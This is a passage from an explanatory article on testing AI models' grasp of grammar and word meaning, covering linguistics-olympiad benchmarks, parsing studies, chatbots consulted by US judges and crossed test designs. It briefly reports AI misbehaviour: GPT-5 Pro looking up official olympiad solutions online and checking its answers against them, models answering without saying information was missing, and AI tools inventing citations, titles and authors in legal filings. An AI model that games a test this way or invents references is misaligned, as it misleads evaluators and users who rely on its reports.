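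o1 found the right environment in 19 of the 30 languages. Nobody had written about these languages, so memory can't explain the result. The model also found some rules that are rare in real languages, such as one that voices consonants at the ends of words.

### What "as well as an expert" rested on

No linguist took the test behind Quanta Magazine's headline that AI models analyse language "As Well As a Human Expert" and Pohl's claim that chatbots can analyse sentences "like a trained linguist". The graduate students only marked the answers, so there is no human score to compare with o1's 63% on sound rules. A good student might have found 29 of the 30 rules or only 22. Beguš and colleagues describe o1 as "still often far from perfect" and suggest that linguistics students practise by correcting its mistakes.

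The headline also refers to "models", but only one of the four did well. The study is good evidence that o1 could do a kind of analysis that earlier models mostly couldn't.

One of Quanta's examples shows how hard such answers are to grade. Asked to add a layer of nesting to "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", o1 inserted "who lived in lands we cherish" after "we revere". The article's bracketing puts the new clause inside "we revere", but most linguists would put it beside "we revere", as a second description of "the ancients". The new sentence is still grammatical, and a grader could reasonably pass or fail the answer.

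### Labelling every word and phrase

Linguists who study large collections of text need a correct label for every word and phrase, and other studies from 2025 found that models often got these labels wrong. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models*, found that even the best model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, misidentified embedded clauses, missed verb phrases and confused complex noun phrases with clauses. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) compared language models with dedicated parsers, programs built to work out sentence structure. The language models made significantly more errors overall, but they were less likely to produce sentence trees with too many layers, at least on the type of text the parsers had been trained on.

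The worst figure comes from *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), which tested GPT-4o on linking each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The keys are here", for example, "the" depends on "keys".

| Task | GPT-4o | Stanford Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Label each word's class (noun, verb and so on) | 89.6% | 97.8% |
| Link each word to the right word | 12.4% | 91.3% |
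| Link it correctly and name the relation | 7.9% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o's score of one in eight for linking "the" to the right noun probably reflects trouble with the output format as well as with grammar, since many of its answers were not valid trees. Such formats usually identify words by number, so one miscount early in a sentence can make every later link wrong. In the same study, GPT-4 checked existing analyses of 20 sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach in two places, as in "I saw the man with the telescope". It was right 95% of the time when told which construction to check.

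Models can also be inconsistent when several labels are defensible. *Parsing the Switch* (2025) used a model to annotate text that mixes languages. The model sometimes labelled a repeated phrase as coordination (as if joined by "and") and sometimes gave each repetition its own structure. Either choice is reasonable, but mixing them makes a count of coordinations in the output meaningless. Speakers of Guaraní also pointed out complex words that the model should have split into parts.

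These results are consistent with those of Beguš and colleagues. The graduate students checked whether a tree showed one particular thing, while a parser is scored on whether every link matches the annotators' conventions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also don't reason before answering. Models of that type drew poor trees in Beguš and colleagues' study too, so reasoning models may well label better.

### Olympiad puzzles as a test

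Linguistics olympiads began in the Soviet Union in 1965, according to *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026). Their puzzles suit this kind of test well. Each puzzle is meant to contain everything needed to solve it, and usually concerns a language that contestants won't know. Each also has an official answer, so nobody has to grade a syntax tree. The UK competition publishes the students' average scores as well.

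LingOly (2024) is a test of 1,133 questions from 90 UK puzzles. *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) compares o1's scores on it with the students' averages and with the scores of Claude Opus, the best model in the original study. The table gives average scores for some of the areas. The models' scores count only exact answers.

| Puzzles | Students | Claude Opus (2024) | o1 |
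|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure, second-easiest level | 53% | 81% | 81% |
| Word structure, second-easiest level | 47% | 46% | 71% |
| Sentence structure, hardest level | 47% | 30% | 51% |
| Word structure, hardest level | 44% | 25% | 49% |
| Sound systems, hardest level | 37% | 25% | 31% |

The model o1 scored higher than the average student in most areas, though only slightly higher at the hardest level, and it scored lower on sound systems. It also did badly on puzzles about unfamiliar writing systems, scoring 24.5% at the hardest level compared with 45.2% for students, although there were only five such puzzles. In five matching puzzles that o1 couldn't solve, it listed the options in alphabetical or numerical order.

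These scores probably overstate how well the models analyse unfamiliar languages. The puzzles that o1 solved completely were mostly about well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. A model that knows Turkish can translate the sentences in a Turkish puzzle without using the puzzle's data. On a puzzle about Afrihili, an artificial language with few texts, students averaged 89% and o1 scored 48%.

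In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) checked for contamination by giving GPT-4o the questions without the data. They dropped 22 of 45 LingOly translation puzzles as contaminated, then tested ten models, none newer than 2024, on the rest and on some puzzles from another collection. The more prefixes, suffixes and similar features a puzzle contained, the worse the models did. In a puzzle about Bangime, a language of Mali, most models solved every problem except the one that depended on an affix. Marking the boundaries between word parts raised the better models' scores, so some of the difficulty probably comes from how models split words into tokens.

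### Disguised spelling and missing examples

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LingOly, disguises the languages in olympiad problems by changing their spelling. Experts designed the changes, which gave 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. Swapping "t" with "k" and "a" with "o" throughout the Gilbertese puzzle, for instance, would turn *A takaakaro aiine* into *O kotootora oiine*. The steps of the solution stay the same, but a model that has seen Gilbertese can no longer recognise the words.

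An online summary of *LingOly-TOO* reports that disguising the languages' spelling lowered models' scores by 11% or more and people's by 5.7%. The people presumably didn't know most of the languages to begin with, so strange spelling seems to make a puzzle somewhat harder for anyone. So only part of the models' drop shows that they had relied on prior knowledge.

A puzzle can also test whether a model notices that it lacks the information for an answer. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted a single example from each of 53 UK puzzles. They chose the example by counting the questions that depend on it:

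damage(example) = number of questions that need a word found only in that example

In the Gilbertese puzzle, *ningaabong* appears only in "You will sit tomorrow". Without that sentence, a solver cannot translate "Women will play tomorrow". Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example like this. The researchers told three leading models to say so if the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did, and they often still gave the correct answer.

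The correct answers could come from knowledge of the language, from memory of the published puzzle or from clues in other words. The method treats every word as a unit, so it misses cases where a solver could rebuild a word from its parts. The failure to abstain is more worrying for fieldworkers, because their notes often lack the crucial example and a model will probably propose a translation anyway.

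### A model with web access

In August 2025, shortly after that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, the doctoral student yongzx tested a newer model, GPT-5 Pro, on two parts of the Team Contest (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, 2025). Contestants had to match forms in Camling, a language of Nepal, with their meanings. Without web access, GPT-5 Pro got 8 of 98 items right. It had fully solved three of the six problems from that year's mathematics olympiad.

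With web access, GPT-5 Pro did very well. A summary of its reasoning showed that it looked up tables of Camling verb endings, and for one part it stated that it had checked its answers against the official solutions. The score therefore measured how well it searched. It still got 6 of 10 items wrong in a less widely spoken dialect of Camling.

Web access contaminates a test when the official solutions are online, because the model can look them up. GPT-5 Pro searched the web unless the prompt forbade it, so anyone who runs such a test in a chatbot has to switch searching off. Searching is fine for a user who only wants the answer, but results obtained with web access are weak evidence of how well the model would analyse a fieldworker's unpublished notes, which have no official solution online.

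### Unpublished problems and a human jury

The best evidence on this question comes from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) obtained the five Individual Contest problems before they became public, so no model could have seen them in training. The problems covered sounds and spelling in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour words in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo.

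Members of the olympiad's jury graded five AI systems with the rubrics they use for students, without knowing which system had written each answer. At least two jurors graded each problem and settled their differences by discussion. The rubrics give points for answers and for each rule the solver explains correctly.

| System | Jury score (of 100) | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 79.5 | 75.1 |
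| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers of four mid-sized open models | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winner of an open contest for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| 11th place in that contest | 2.5 | 14.6 |

Gold medals started at 70.0 that year, and Claude's score would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini's score would have earned a silver medal, which started at 58.4. The other three systems did worse than half of the contestants. The combination of four models had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose its best answer to each task by checking the answers against the solutions.

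The two contest entries ran on very limited hardware, so their scores reflect the abilities of small models more than those of AI in general. But a gold-level result from Claude on unpublished problems is strong evidence that a model can infer rules from unfamiliar data, and much better evidence than a score on old puzzles.

### Automatic scores and jury scores

The automatic score combines two measures. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are completely right. The other, chrF, gives partial credit for sharing short runs of letters with the right answer:

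automatic score = √(exact match × chrF)

The winning small model had an exact match of 12.4% and a chrF of 31.6, for an automatic score of 19.8. The jury gave it 5.9. The automatic score gives credit for near misses, including words that a model copied from the problem, and it ignores bad explanations. For the two strong models, the automatic score was about four points too low, because the jury gives points for a correct rule even if the final answer has a mistake.

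The jury and the automatic method ranked the five systems in the same order, so automatic scoring is probably good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is less useful for finding out what a model is good at. On the Komnzo problem, the jury gave Claude 16 and the automatic method gave it 9.2, while on Yélî Dnye the scores were 10.5 and 16. Some of these differences arise because the automatic method weighted every task equally, whereas the jury gave each problem 20 points.

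Formatting also affects the automatic score. Claude's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1 after the researchers cleaned up its answers, for example by removing item labels, even though its analysis had not changed.

### What the jury found in the explanations

*LingBench++* (2025) criticised olympiad benchmarks for checking final answers but not the reasoning. For a fieldworker, the explanation matters more than any single translation, and the jury's comments suggest that the explanation was often the weaker part of the models' work.

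The models sometimes gave contradictory explanations of the same thing. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini explained the words for certain objects as coming from doubled colour words. In a later task directly about how colour words are formed, it gave the standard analysis, in which some colour words come from doubling and others from comparisons. The contradictions are partly due to the test design, because the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task, while human contestants write one for the whole problem. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about the same data on different days could get similar contradictions.

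Even the strongest models missed generalisations that some students found. In Komnzo, an "a" appears inside the verb in sentences about the less recent past, but no model identified it as a separate unit. Gemini also divided one Komnzo verb in the wrong place, then added a sound rule to explain why its proposed stem didn't fit. A wrong analysis with an extra rule can still produce the right forms, so a test of final answers may not reveal the error.

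Weaker models had more basic problems. One wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" follows the subject, when it always does in the data. Others invented words or sounds that didn't appear in the problem.

Contestants and models mostly struggled with the same things. Across all the points in the grading schemes, the share of contestants who earned a point correlated with the share of models that did (ρ = 0.57). Exceptions included Komnzo, which was easier for the models, and Iquito, which was easier for the contestants.

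### Did the models already know the languages?

Because the problems were unpublished, the models could not have memorised the solutions, but they could still have known something about the languages. Each of the five languages has a short English Wikipedia article, and some have published grammars. Sánchez and colleagues looked for signs that such knowledge had helped the models.

They first gave nine large models multiple-choice questions about the languages. The models scored 73% to 94% on facts such as where a language is spoken, and 38% to 75% on picking out a real word, where guessing would give 25%. Models that knew more about the languages didn't reliably solve the problems better. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, beat Claude on both quizzes (94% to 85% on facts, 73% to 53% on words), but scored 45.2 on the olympiad problems in automatic grading, compared with Claude's 75.1.

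They also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems and ran seven models again. Five models scored lower and two higher, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude lost about three points. Yélî Dnye was the only language with a significant average drop, of 5.8 points. Its name reveals part of an answer, because *dnye* means "language" and one item asks for a translation of *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

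Sánchez and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge doesn't significantly help the models, but their results varied so much between runs and tasks that they could have missed a sizeable effect. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10. The test also left the words unchanged, and most of the models could recognise some of them. Changing the spelling, as LingOly-TOO does, would be a stricter test. But the quizzes make it unlikely that knowledge of the languages explains Claude's lead over the other models.

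### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results

GPT-5 Pro's score of 8 out of 98 and Claude's gold-level score a year later come from tests that have little in common, so they are weak evidence of an enormous leap.

| | GPT-5 Pro trial, 2025 | IOL-AI Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Two parts of a problem for teams of four | Five problems for individuals |
| Languages | Camling | Five |
| Answers | Matching letters only | Matching, blanks, translations and explanations |
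| Input | Screenshots | Text |
| Grading | Number of correct letters | Olympiad jury |

The matching format alone could account for much of the gap. Majmudar and colleagues turned translation puzzles into matching puzzles and found that both expert solvers and models tended to get a matching puzzle either entirely right or entirely wrong. One wrong assumption early on can make every later match wrong, so a score near zero on one language is weak evidence of a general inability. The two tests also used models from different companies, so they can't show how much any one company's models improved.

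Linguini, a set of 894 questions from past international olympiads, allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *Linguini*, and every model they tested scored below 25%. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave exact answers 33.8% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 33.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 26.9%. The two studies may have scored answers slightly differently, but models have clearly improved, though much less dramatically than a jump from 8% to a gold medal would suggest.

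The models also rank differently on Linguini. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude 51.5 to 43.7 on Linguini's combined automatic score, but lost 52.2 to 75.1 on the 2026 problems. The 2026 set had only 14 tasks, so Claude's lead there may depend partly on which problems the olympiad chose.

The jury's grades cover only those five systems. Sánchez and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, because using it requires letting the company retain the data. The strongest models of late 2026 may well score above 79.5, but graders would have to read their explanations to determine whether those are also more consistent.

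## Linguistic questions put to chatbots in courts, classrooms and research

Judges, language learners and linguists already ask chatbots linguistic questions. These cases show what people ask and what depends on the answers, such as an insurance payout or a longer prison sentence. But real questions rarely come with a known correct answer, so wrong replies can go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many do.

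### What "landscaping" means

US judges often read the words of a law or contract according to their ordinary meaning, as nonspecialist speakers of American English would understand them. This turns some legal disputes into linguistic questions. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard one such dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). A landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline, and a child was hurt on it. He wanted his insurer to cover the claim, but his policy covered "landscaping" without defining the word.

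Judge Kevin Newsom looked in several dictionaries and couldn't find a clear criterion for what counts as "landscaping". Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It gave a broad definition that included paths, fences and water features, with either aesthetic or practical aims. When it was asked directly about installing an in-ground trampoline, its answer was that this could be part of landscaping. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer.

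The answers didn't affect the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. But Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges consider chatbots as one aid alongside dictionaries.

Newsom's main reason for favoring chatbots is that they learn from a wide range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, and can therefore predict how people use words. He adds that they are cheap and sensitive to context, and that a judge can publish the exact question and reply. By contrast, judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Newsom considers surveys of the public impractical for courts. He also prefers chatbots to corpus linguistics, in which researchers count a word's uses in a large collection of texts, because critics say that the people who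 compile such collections have too much discretion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* argues instead that corpus tools have the advantage.

Newsom's main reason assumes that a model's definition of a word draws on all the uses in its training data. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think models more likely imitate what people have written about words, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping is consistent with this view. It began with "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Newsom may have received a paraphrase of a source he already had.

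A model's definition can also leave out a regional meaning. When Newsom's office asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", ChatGPT gave only the sled meaning, although in parts of the American South and Midland the word also means a knitted cap. Newsom took this as a reminder to include context in the question, but that only helps a judge who already knows the other meaning.

### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

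In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him without touching him. If so, the sentencing guidelines called for a longer sentence. The court followed its precedents and upheld the longer sentence. Newsom agreed that the precedents were binding but thought they were wrong. He again consulted chatbots, partly because dictionaries don't define the whole phrase.

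When he asked Claude the same question twice, he got slightly different answers, which worried him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The replies varied in length and in their examples, but he found a "common core" in all thirty, which was that restraint requires tangible force, applied by hand or with a device. He came to see the variation as a point in the models' favour, since people on the street would also word their answers differently.

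Asking chatbots the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking people on the street, who learned the language from different speakers. One model's replies vary because the software picks words partly at random, so thirty replies from three models represent far fewer than thirty independent opinions. Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a different wording would change the answer.

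The replies were less useful for the disputed case than their common core suggests, because they mostly listed typical examples such as handcuffs, straps and holding someone down. One of Claude's ten replies also included blocking a person's path, which needs no contact. At least five federal appeals courts require something more physical than a pointed gun, while the Eleventh Circuit and at least four others do not.

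### Other cases

By August 2025, *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) had found only two cases in which US courts openly relied on generative AI in their legal analysis: *Snell* and *Ross v. United States* (2025). In *Ross*, the D.C. Court of Appeals overturned the animal cruelty conviction of a defendant who had left her dog in a car on a 98-degree day (about 37 °C). A dissenting judge cited ChatGPT as evidence that everyone knows this is dangerous, and, according to the National Law Review, the majority used ChatGPT too. The dispute was about common knowledge, so it offers little evidence about chatbots and word meaning.

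In March 2026, a federal court in Illinois ruled on *Chaudhry v. Thorsen*, in which the defendants had made statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student, according to *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). The defendants submitted a chatbot's answer to show that a "groomer" could be a man on his wedding day, a servant in a royal household or someone who cares for animals. The judge rejected this and found only one possible meaning in context. All the chatbot's definitions exist, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was to treat a list of possible meanings as evidence of what a reader would understand.

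A chatbot's answer did not decide the outcome in any of these cases. But the count includes only judges who disclosed using a chatbot, and a judge or clerk who asks one privately leaves no record to check.

### Testing the practice on 138 insurance disputes

Unlike most questions people actually ask chatbots, questions about ordinary meaning could have a reference answer. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to ask 100 ordinary speakers. That may be impractical for every lawsuit, but researchers can do it to test the models.

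Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier survey, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US judged whether a policy covered a loss. About 30 people judged each dispute. In one dispute, Steve's car insurance covers "accessories", and an accident damages a GPS navigation system in his car.

The researchers put the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They worded the question in nine ways. The simplest asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the order of the answers, added "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B. The researchers took the answer to which a model gave the higher probability as its verdict.

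Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. This result makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because some wordings would confuse people too. One asks whether the model *disagrees* with the statement that John is *not* covered. The survey participants answered only one version, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a verdict that differed from the others, the models were consistent in only 33% of cases.

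Some of the inconsistency came from models whose answers hardly depended on the dispute. "Yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others, so a model that always answered "yes" and always chose option A would split five to four on every dispute. The smallest Llama chat model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes and answered "yes" to the simplest question every time.

To compare models with people, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer:

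Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered)

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the share of people who answered "covered":

share of people = m × Δ + c

The table gives the R² for each model's best wording, which is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that this line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the line correctly predicted the majority's answer.

| Model | Disputes with the same verdict in at least 8 of 9 wordings | R² | Agreement with the human majority |
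|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 of 138 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 chat (70 billion parameters) | 2 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral chat (8 billion) | 19 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 chat (1 billion) | 0 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Always answering "covered" | | | 61% |

GPT-4 clearly picked up something about how people read these policies. But its 83% score overstates how well it would do for a judge, who could not choose the best of nine wordings or use the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts, as the researchers did. GPT-4's probabilities also exaggerated how much people agree. When it was certain that the policy did not cover the loss, the fitted line still predicts that about 30% of people would say it did.

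In one dispute, Belinda fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks. Her policy covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly preferred "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. Its answer may have been based on the phrase "internal source", which the question asked about, without accounting for the fact that paint isn't water.

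Purushothama and colleagues argue that being wrong about one dispute in six defeats the purpose of such a tool, but that depends on how well the alternative does. A judge relying on intuition and a dictionary would also sometimes misjudge the majority view, and the study didn't measure how often. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, the law professors who introduced the term "generative interpretation" for this use of models, argue that the method only has to resist misuse better than existing methods do.

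The evidence is worst for the models on resistance to misuse. A lawyer could try several wordings and submit the one that helps the client. Newsom thinks that full disclosure makes chatbots less vulnerable than dictionaries to this kind of selection, but disclosure helps only if lawyers also report the attempts that went against them. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Choi that generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions, which Arbel and Hoffman had tested with 20. Choi found that the wording mattered considerably across several models, so one prompt can mislead, as it can with questions about grammaticality.

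### Which question should a judge ask?

Newsom could reply that these studies test the wrong question. In his *Snell* opinion, he concluded that judges should ask a model for a word's general meaning, as they would consult a dictionary, and apply it to the facts themselves. Purushothama and colleagues mostly tested how models apply meanings to facts. Asking only for a definition avoids some errors but leaves the judge with the harder task of applying it. ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" is broad enough to include almost any change to a yard, so the judge would still have to decide whether installing the trampoline counts as landscaping.

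A May 2026 law review article by Newsom and his chief clerk, Alana Frederick, summarised in Colorado Lawyer, makes this reply harder to defend. It distinguishes a word's ordinary meaning from people's ordinary understanding of it. Their example is a teacher who takes a basket of live snails on a train whose rules require tickets for animals. Snails are animals, but passengers may well not read the rule as covering snails. Frederick and Newsom think models can help judges find out how people understand such a rule. If so, it is fair to test a model by comparing its verdicts on particular cases with people's verdicts.

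In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the word "vehicle" includes things like buses, bicycles and skateboards. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the distribution of replies with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers, because a single "best" answer hides how divided speakers are. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a law student's analysis of Newsom's two opinions, also recommends collecting many replies and looking for patterns, although it considers wide adoption undesirable for now.

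All of these tests used old models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no post-training because they were testing an argument about the amount of training text. Their results are therefore strong evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, which can reason before they answer. Ronald Sandgrund, who wrote the Colorado Lawyer article, repeatedly asked chatbots about "Wilderness Frisbee", a game described in a single published article. The answers were inconsistent and full of invented details until June 2026, when the three leading models all answered accurately. This is one anecdote, but it is a reason to repeat the larger tests.

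Better accuracy wouldn't answer every objection. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private companies shape how the models use words. Those companies also appear in court as parties. Scher (2026) argues that a judge who consults a model may be breaking the rules against *ex parte* communication, which is contact about a case without the parties present. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because of problems with consistency and accuracy, which newer models could improve.

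### Learners' questions

English learners usually want to know why a sentence is wrong, which a yes or no doesn't tell them. ELQA, a 2023 dataset, contains more than 70,000 questions about English, with answers, from two Stack Exchange forums. The questions came from people who wanted to know the answers, so the dataset covers things that grammar tests tend to miss, such as why a correct sentence sounds odd or how two near-synonyms differ.

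Linguistic questions put to chatbots are hard to use as a test because they rarely have one right answer. Forum users vote on each other's replies, which gives a rough ranking, but replies that merely sound convincing also get votes. The person asking is unlikely to notice a plausible mistake because they don't know the answer. Someone with a good command of grammar has to read and judge each explanation.

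An explanation can be wrong even when the correction is right. Suppose a learner writes "The keys is on the table", and a chatbot changes "is" to "are", saying that the verb must agree with the noun just before it. That rule is wrong, and a learner who follows it will write "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A test that graded only the corrected sentence would miss this error.

The high scores on English grammar points reported earlier are therefore encouraging but incomplete. GPT-5's 39 out of 39 shows that it can tell good sentences from bad ones in common cases, but it is weaker evidence that the model's reasons are correct. The problem can be reversed in less well-documented languages. In Luxembourgish, GPT-5 was much better at matching rules to sentences than at spotting errors.

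### Linguists' own use

Linguists also use models to find literature and label data. One common kind of labelling is glossing, which means writing the meaning or grammatical function of each part of a word beneath it. Labelling is easy to check in principle, because a linguist can correct a sample by hand, but checking one kind of label may not reveal errors in another. In one of the parsing studies described earlier, GPT-4o labelled word classes correctly nine times in ten but linked only about one word in eight to the right word.

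A small check can be enough. Suppose a model glosses 10,000 words and a linguist finds 10 errors in a random sample of 200. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%, so the whole set probably contains between 300 and 900 errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on the research question. That many errors would hardly affect a count of common nouns, but they could ruin a study of a rare suffix, especially if the model makes most of its errors on rare forms.

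AI tools have failed more visibly at finding references, and the best-documented failures come from law. Ehrlich describes a patent lawyer who filed a chart with 48 AI-supplied citations, only two of them real. The lawyer had asked the tool to confirm that the quotations were verbatim, then gave the results to a second AI tool, which also missed the errors. In another case, a lawyer used Claude to format a reference to a real article. Claude kept the correct link, volume and page numbers but invented the title and authors, and a manual check missed the mistake.

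The opposing lawyers found that mistake because they had a motive to check the filing. Reviewers of a linguistics paper have less reason to look up every reference, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed. Errors can also spread from the literature to the models and back. Colorado Lawyer cites a report about a scientist who invented a disease and posted two fake papers on it. Chatbots presented the disease as real, and peer-reviewed work later cited the fake papers.

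The legal cases date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. No comparable count exists for linguists, whose public debate has mostly been about whether using the tools is acceptable at all. In *Linguists don't agree about AI*, the linguist Amy Rose Deal (2026) lists uses that her colleagues disagree about, including generating text for papers, job applications and recommendation letters, and using chatbots to learn about a topic or find references. Her list is based on conversations and on what linguists write online, so it shows that they disagree but not how many are on each side.

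Journals have increasingly responded by requiring authors to declare their use of AI. *Language*, one of the field's main journals, asks for the tool's name and version, the dates of use, how others can access it and a full description of how the author used it. Deal, a semanticist, points out that the guidelines mix "must" and "should", which makes it unclear what is compulsory. The declared details could help another linguist rerun an annotation, as long as the company still offers the same model. The list doesn't include an error rate, which readers would need most to judge the data.

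Declaring AI use can also harm the author. Deal warns that some linguists, including powerful ones, will think less of a paper with AI-generated text and may refuse to read or cite it, which is a serious risk for junior scholars. She thinks text provokes the strongest reactions because academic writing is a conversation, and readers expect the words to be the author's own. A linguist who used a model only to gloss data might face less hostility, but readers may not notice the difference if the declaration is brief. Fear of hostility could also tempt authors to leave out their AI use, and then readers wouldn't know which data needs checking.

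## Building a test from the structure of language

A testable claim about a chatbot's grammar specifies a kind of question, a point of grammar, a language and a model version. For example, the claim could be that GPT-6.2 Astra, when asked whether an English sentence is grammatical, detects a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, even if another noun comes between them. A good result would support only that claim. "Chatbots know English grammar" is too broad to test, because no set of sentences covers all of English grammar.

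Many models can reason before they reply, and the amount of reasoning can change the score a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked models simple questions in groups of four and counted a group as passed only if every answer was right on several tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 68% of the groups at its highest reasoning setting and 35% at a low one. Published test results should therefore include the model's settings, the date and whether the model could search the web.

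### Crossing the factors

In "The key to the cabinets is missing", the verb agrees with the subject, "key", not with "cabinets". Other rules would also produce "is" in some sentences like this one. To find out which rule a model follows, a tester needs sentences for which the rules predict different verbs. The usual way to get them is a crossed design, which includes every combination of the relevant factors, in this case the number of the subject and the number of the nearer noun.

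| Start of the sentence | Agree with the subject (correct) | Agree with the nearest noun | Always use "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are | is |

The nearest-noun rule works in the first and last rows, where the two nouns match, and fails in the middle two. Its score therefore depends entirely on the mix of sentences:

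score of the nearest-noun rule = 1 − share of items with mismatched nouns

If only a tenth of the items have mismatched nouns, the rule scores 90%, which looks like good knowledge of English. If the four cells are the same size, it scores 50%. Sentences collected from ordinary text, like those in the 2016 Wikipedia test, mostly have matching nouns.

A model could still get all four cells right by using a shortcut, making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. To catch this, the tester needs a construction in which the verb's subject isn't the first noun, such as "The cabinets that the key opens are old". Here "opens" agrees with "key", but the first-noun rule would give "open". The nearest-noun rule gets this verb right, so the test needs both constructions to make each rule fail somewhere. Other shortcuts are always possible, so a high score shows only that the model isn't relying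 on the ones the design excludes.

A second construction is also useful because difficulty varies so much between constructions. The network that Linzen and colleagues trained on agreement in 2016 had an error rate of 3.2% when the words between subject and verb included one mismatched noun but no relative clause. The rate was 9.9% with a relative clause like "that this article lists" and 25% when the clause omitted "that".

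If the model judges single sentences, each opening should appear with both verbs. Half of the sentences are then ungrammatical, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't raise the score. The journal-statement test that had two false statements for every true one lacked this balance.

Crossed designs also work for other rules. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applies one to questions formed out of joined verb phrases, such as "What did Mary go out and buy?" A question word normally needs a gap later in the sentence (here, after "buy"). The score measures how much more a question word helps when there is a gap than when there isn't one. A model's score doesn't rise just because it assigns low probability to question words or to gaps, since those effects cancel out. Across 25 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

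### Reporting every cell

Averaging the results of a crossed test can hide the pattern the test was designed to reveal. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested small models (14 to 410 million parameters) at many points during training. They checked whether the models gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences like "The athletes near the bike know".

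Average accuracy changed little at first and then rose, but accuracy in the individual cells changed in more complicated ways. With "is" and "are", the models began by preferring "is" almost everywhere, presumably because it is the more common word, so they were right on singular subjects and wrong on plural ones. Then they started to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects with no other noun or with a second plural noun, but it fell on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. All the cells improved only after that.

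A model that always chose "is" and a model that always followed the nearest noun would both average 50% on a balanced test. Their scores in each cell would differ, since the first fails on every plural subject and the second on every mismatch. Knowing where a model fails also helps its users decide which sentences to check. Michaelov and Arnett studied only English agreement in very small models, so the stages may differ elsewhere.

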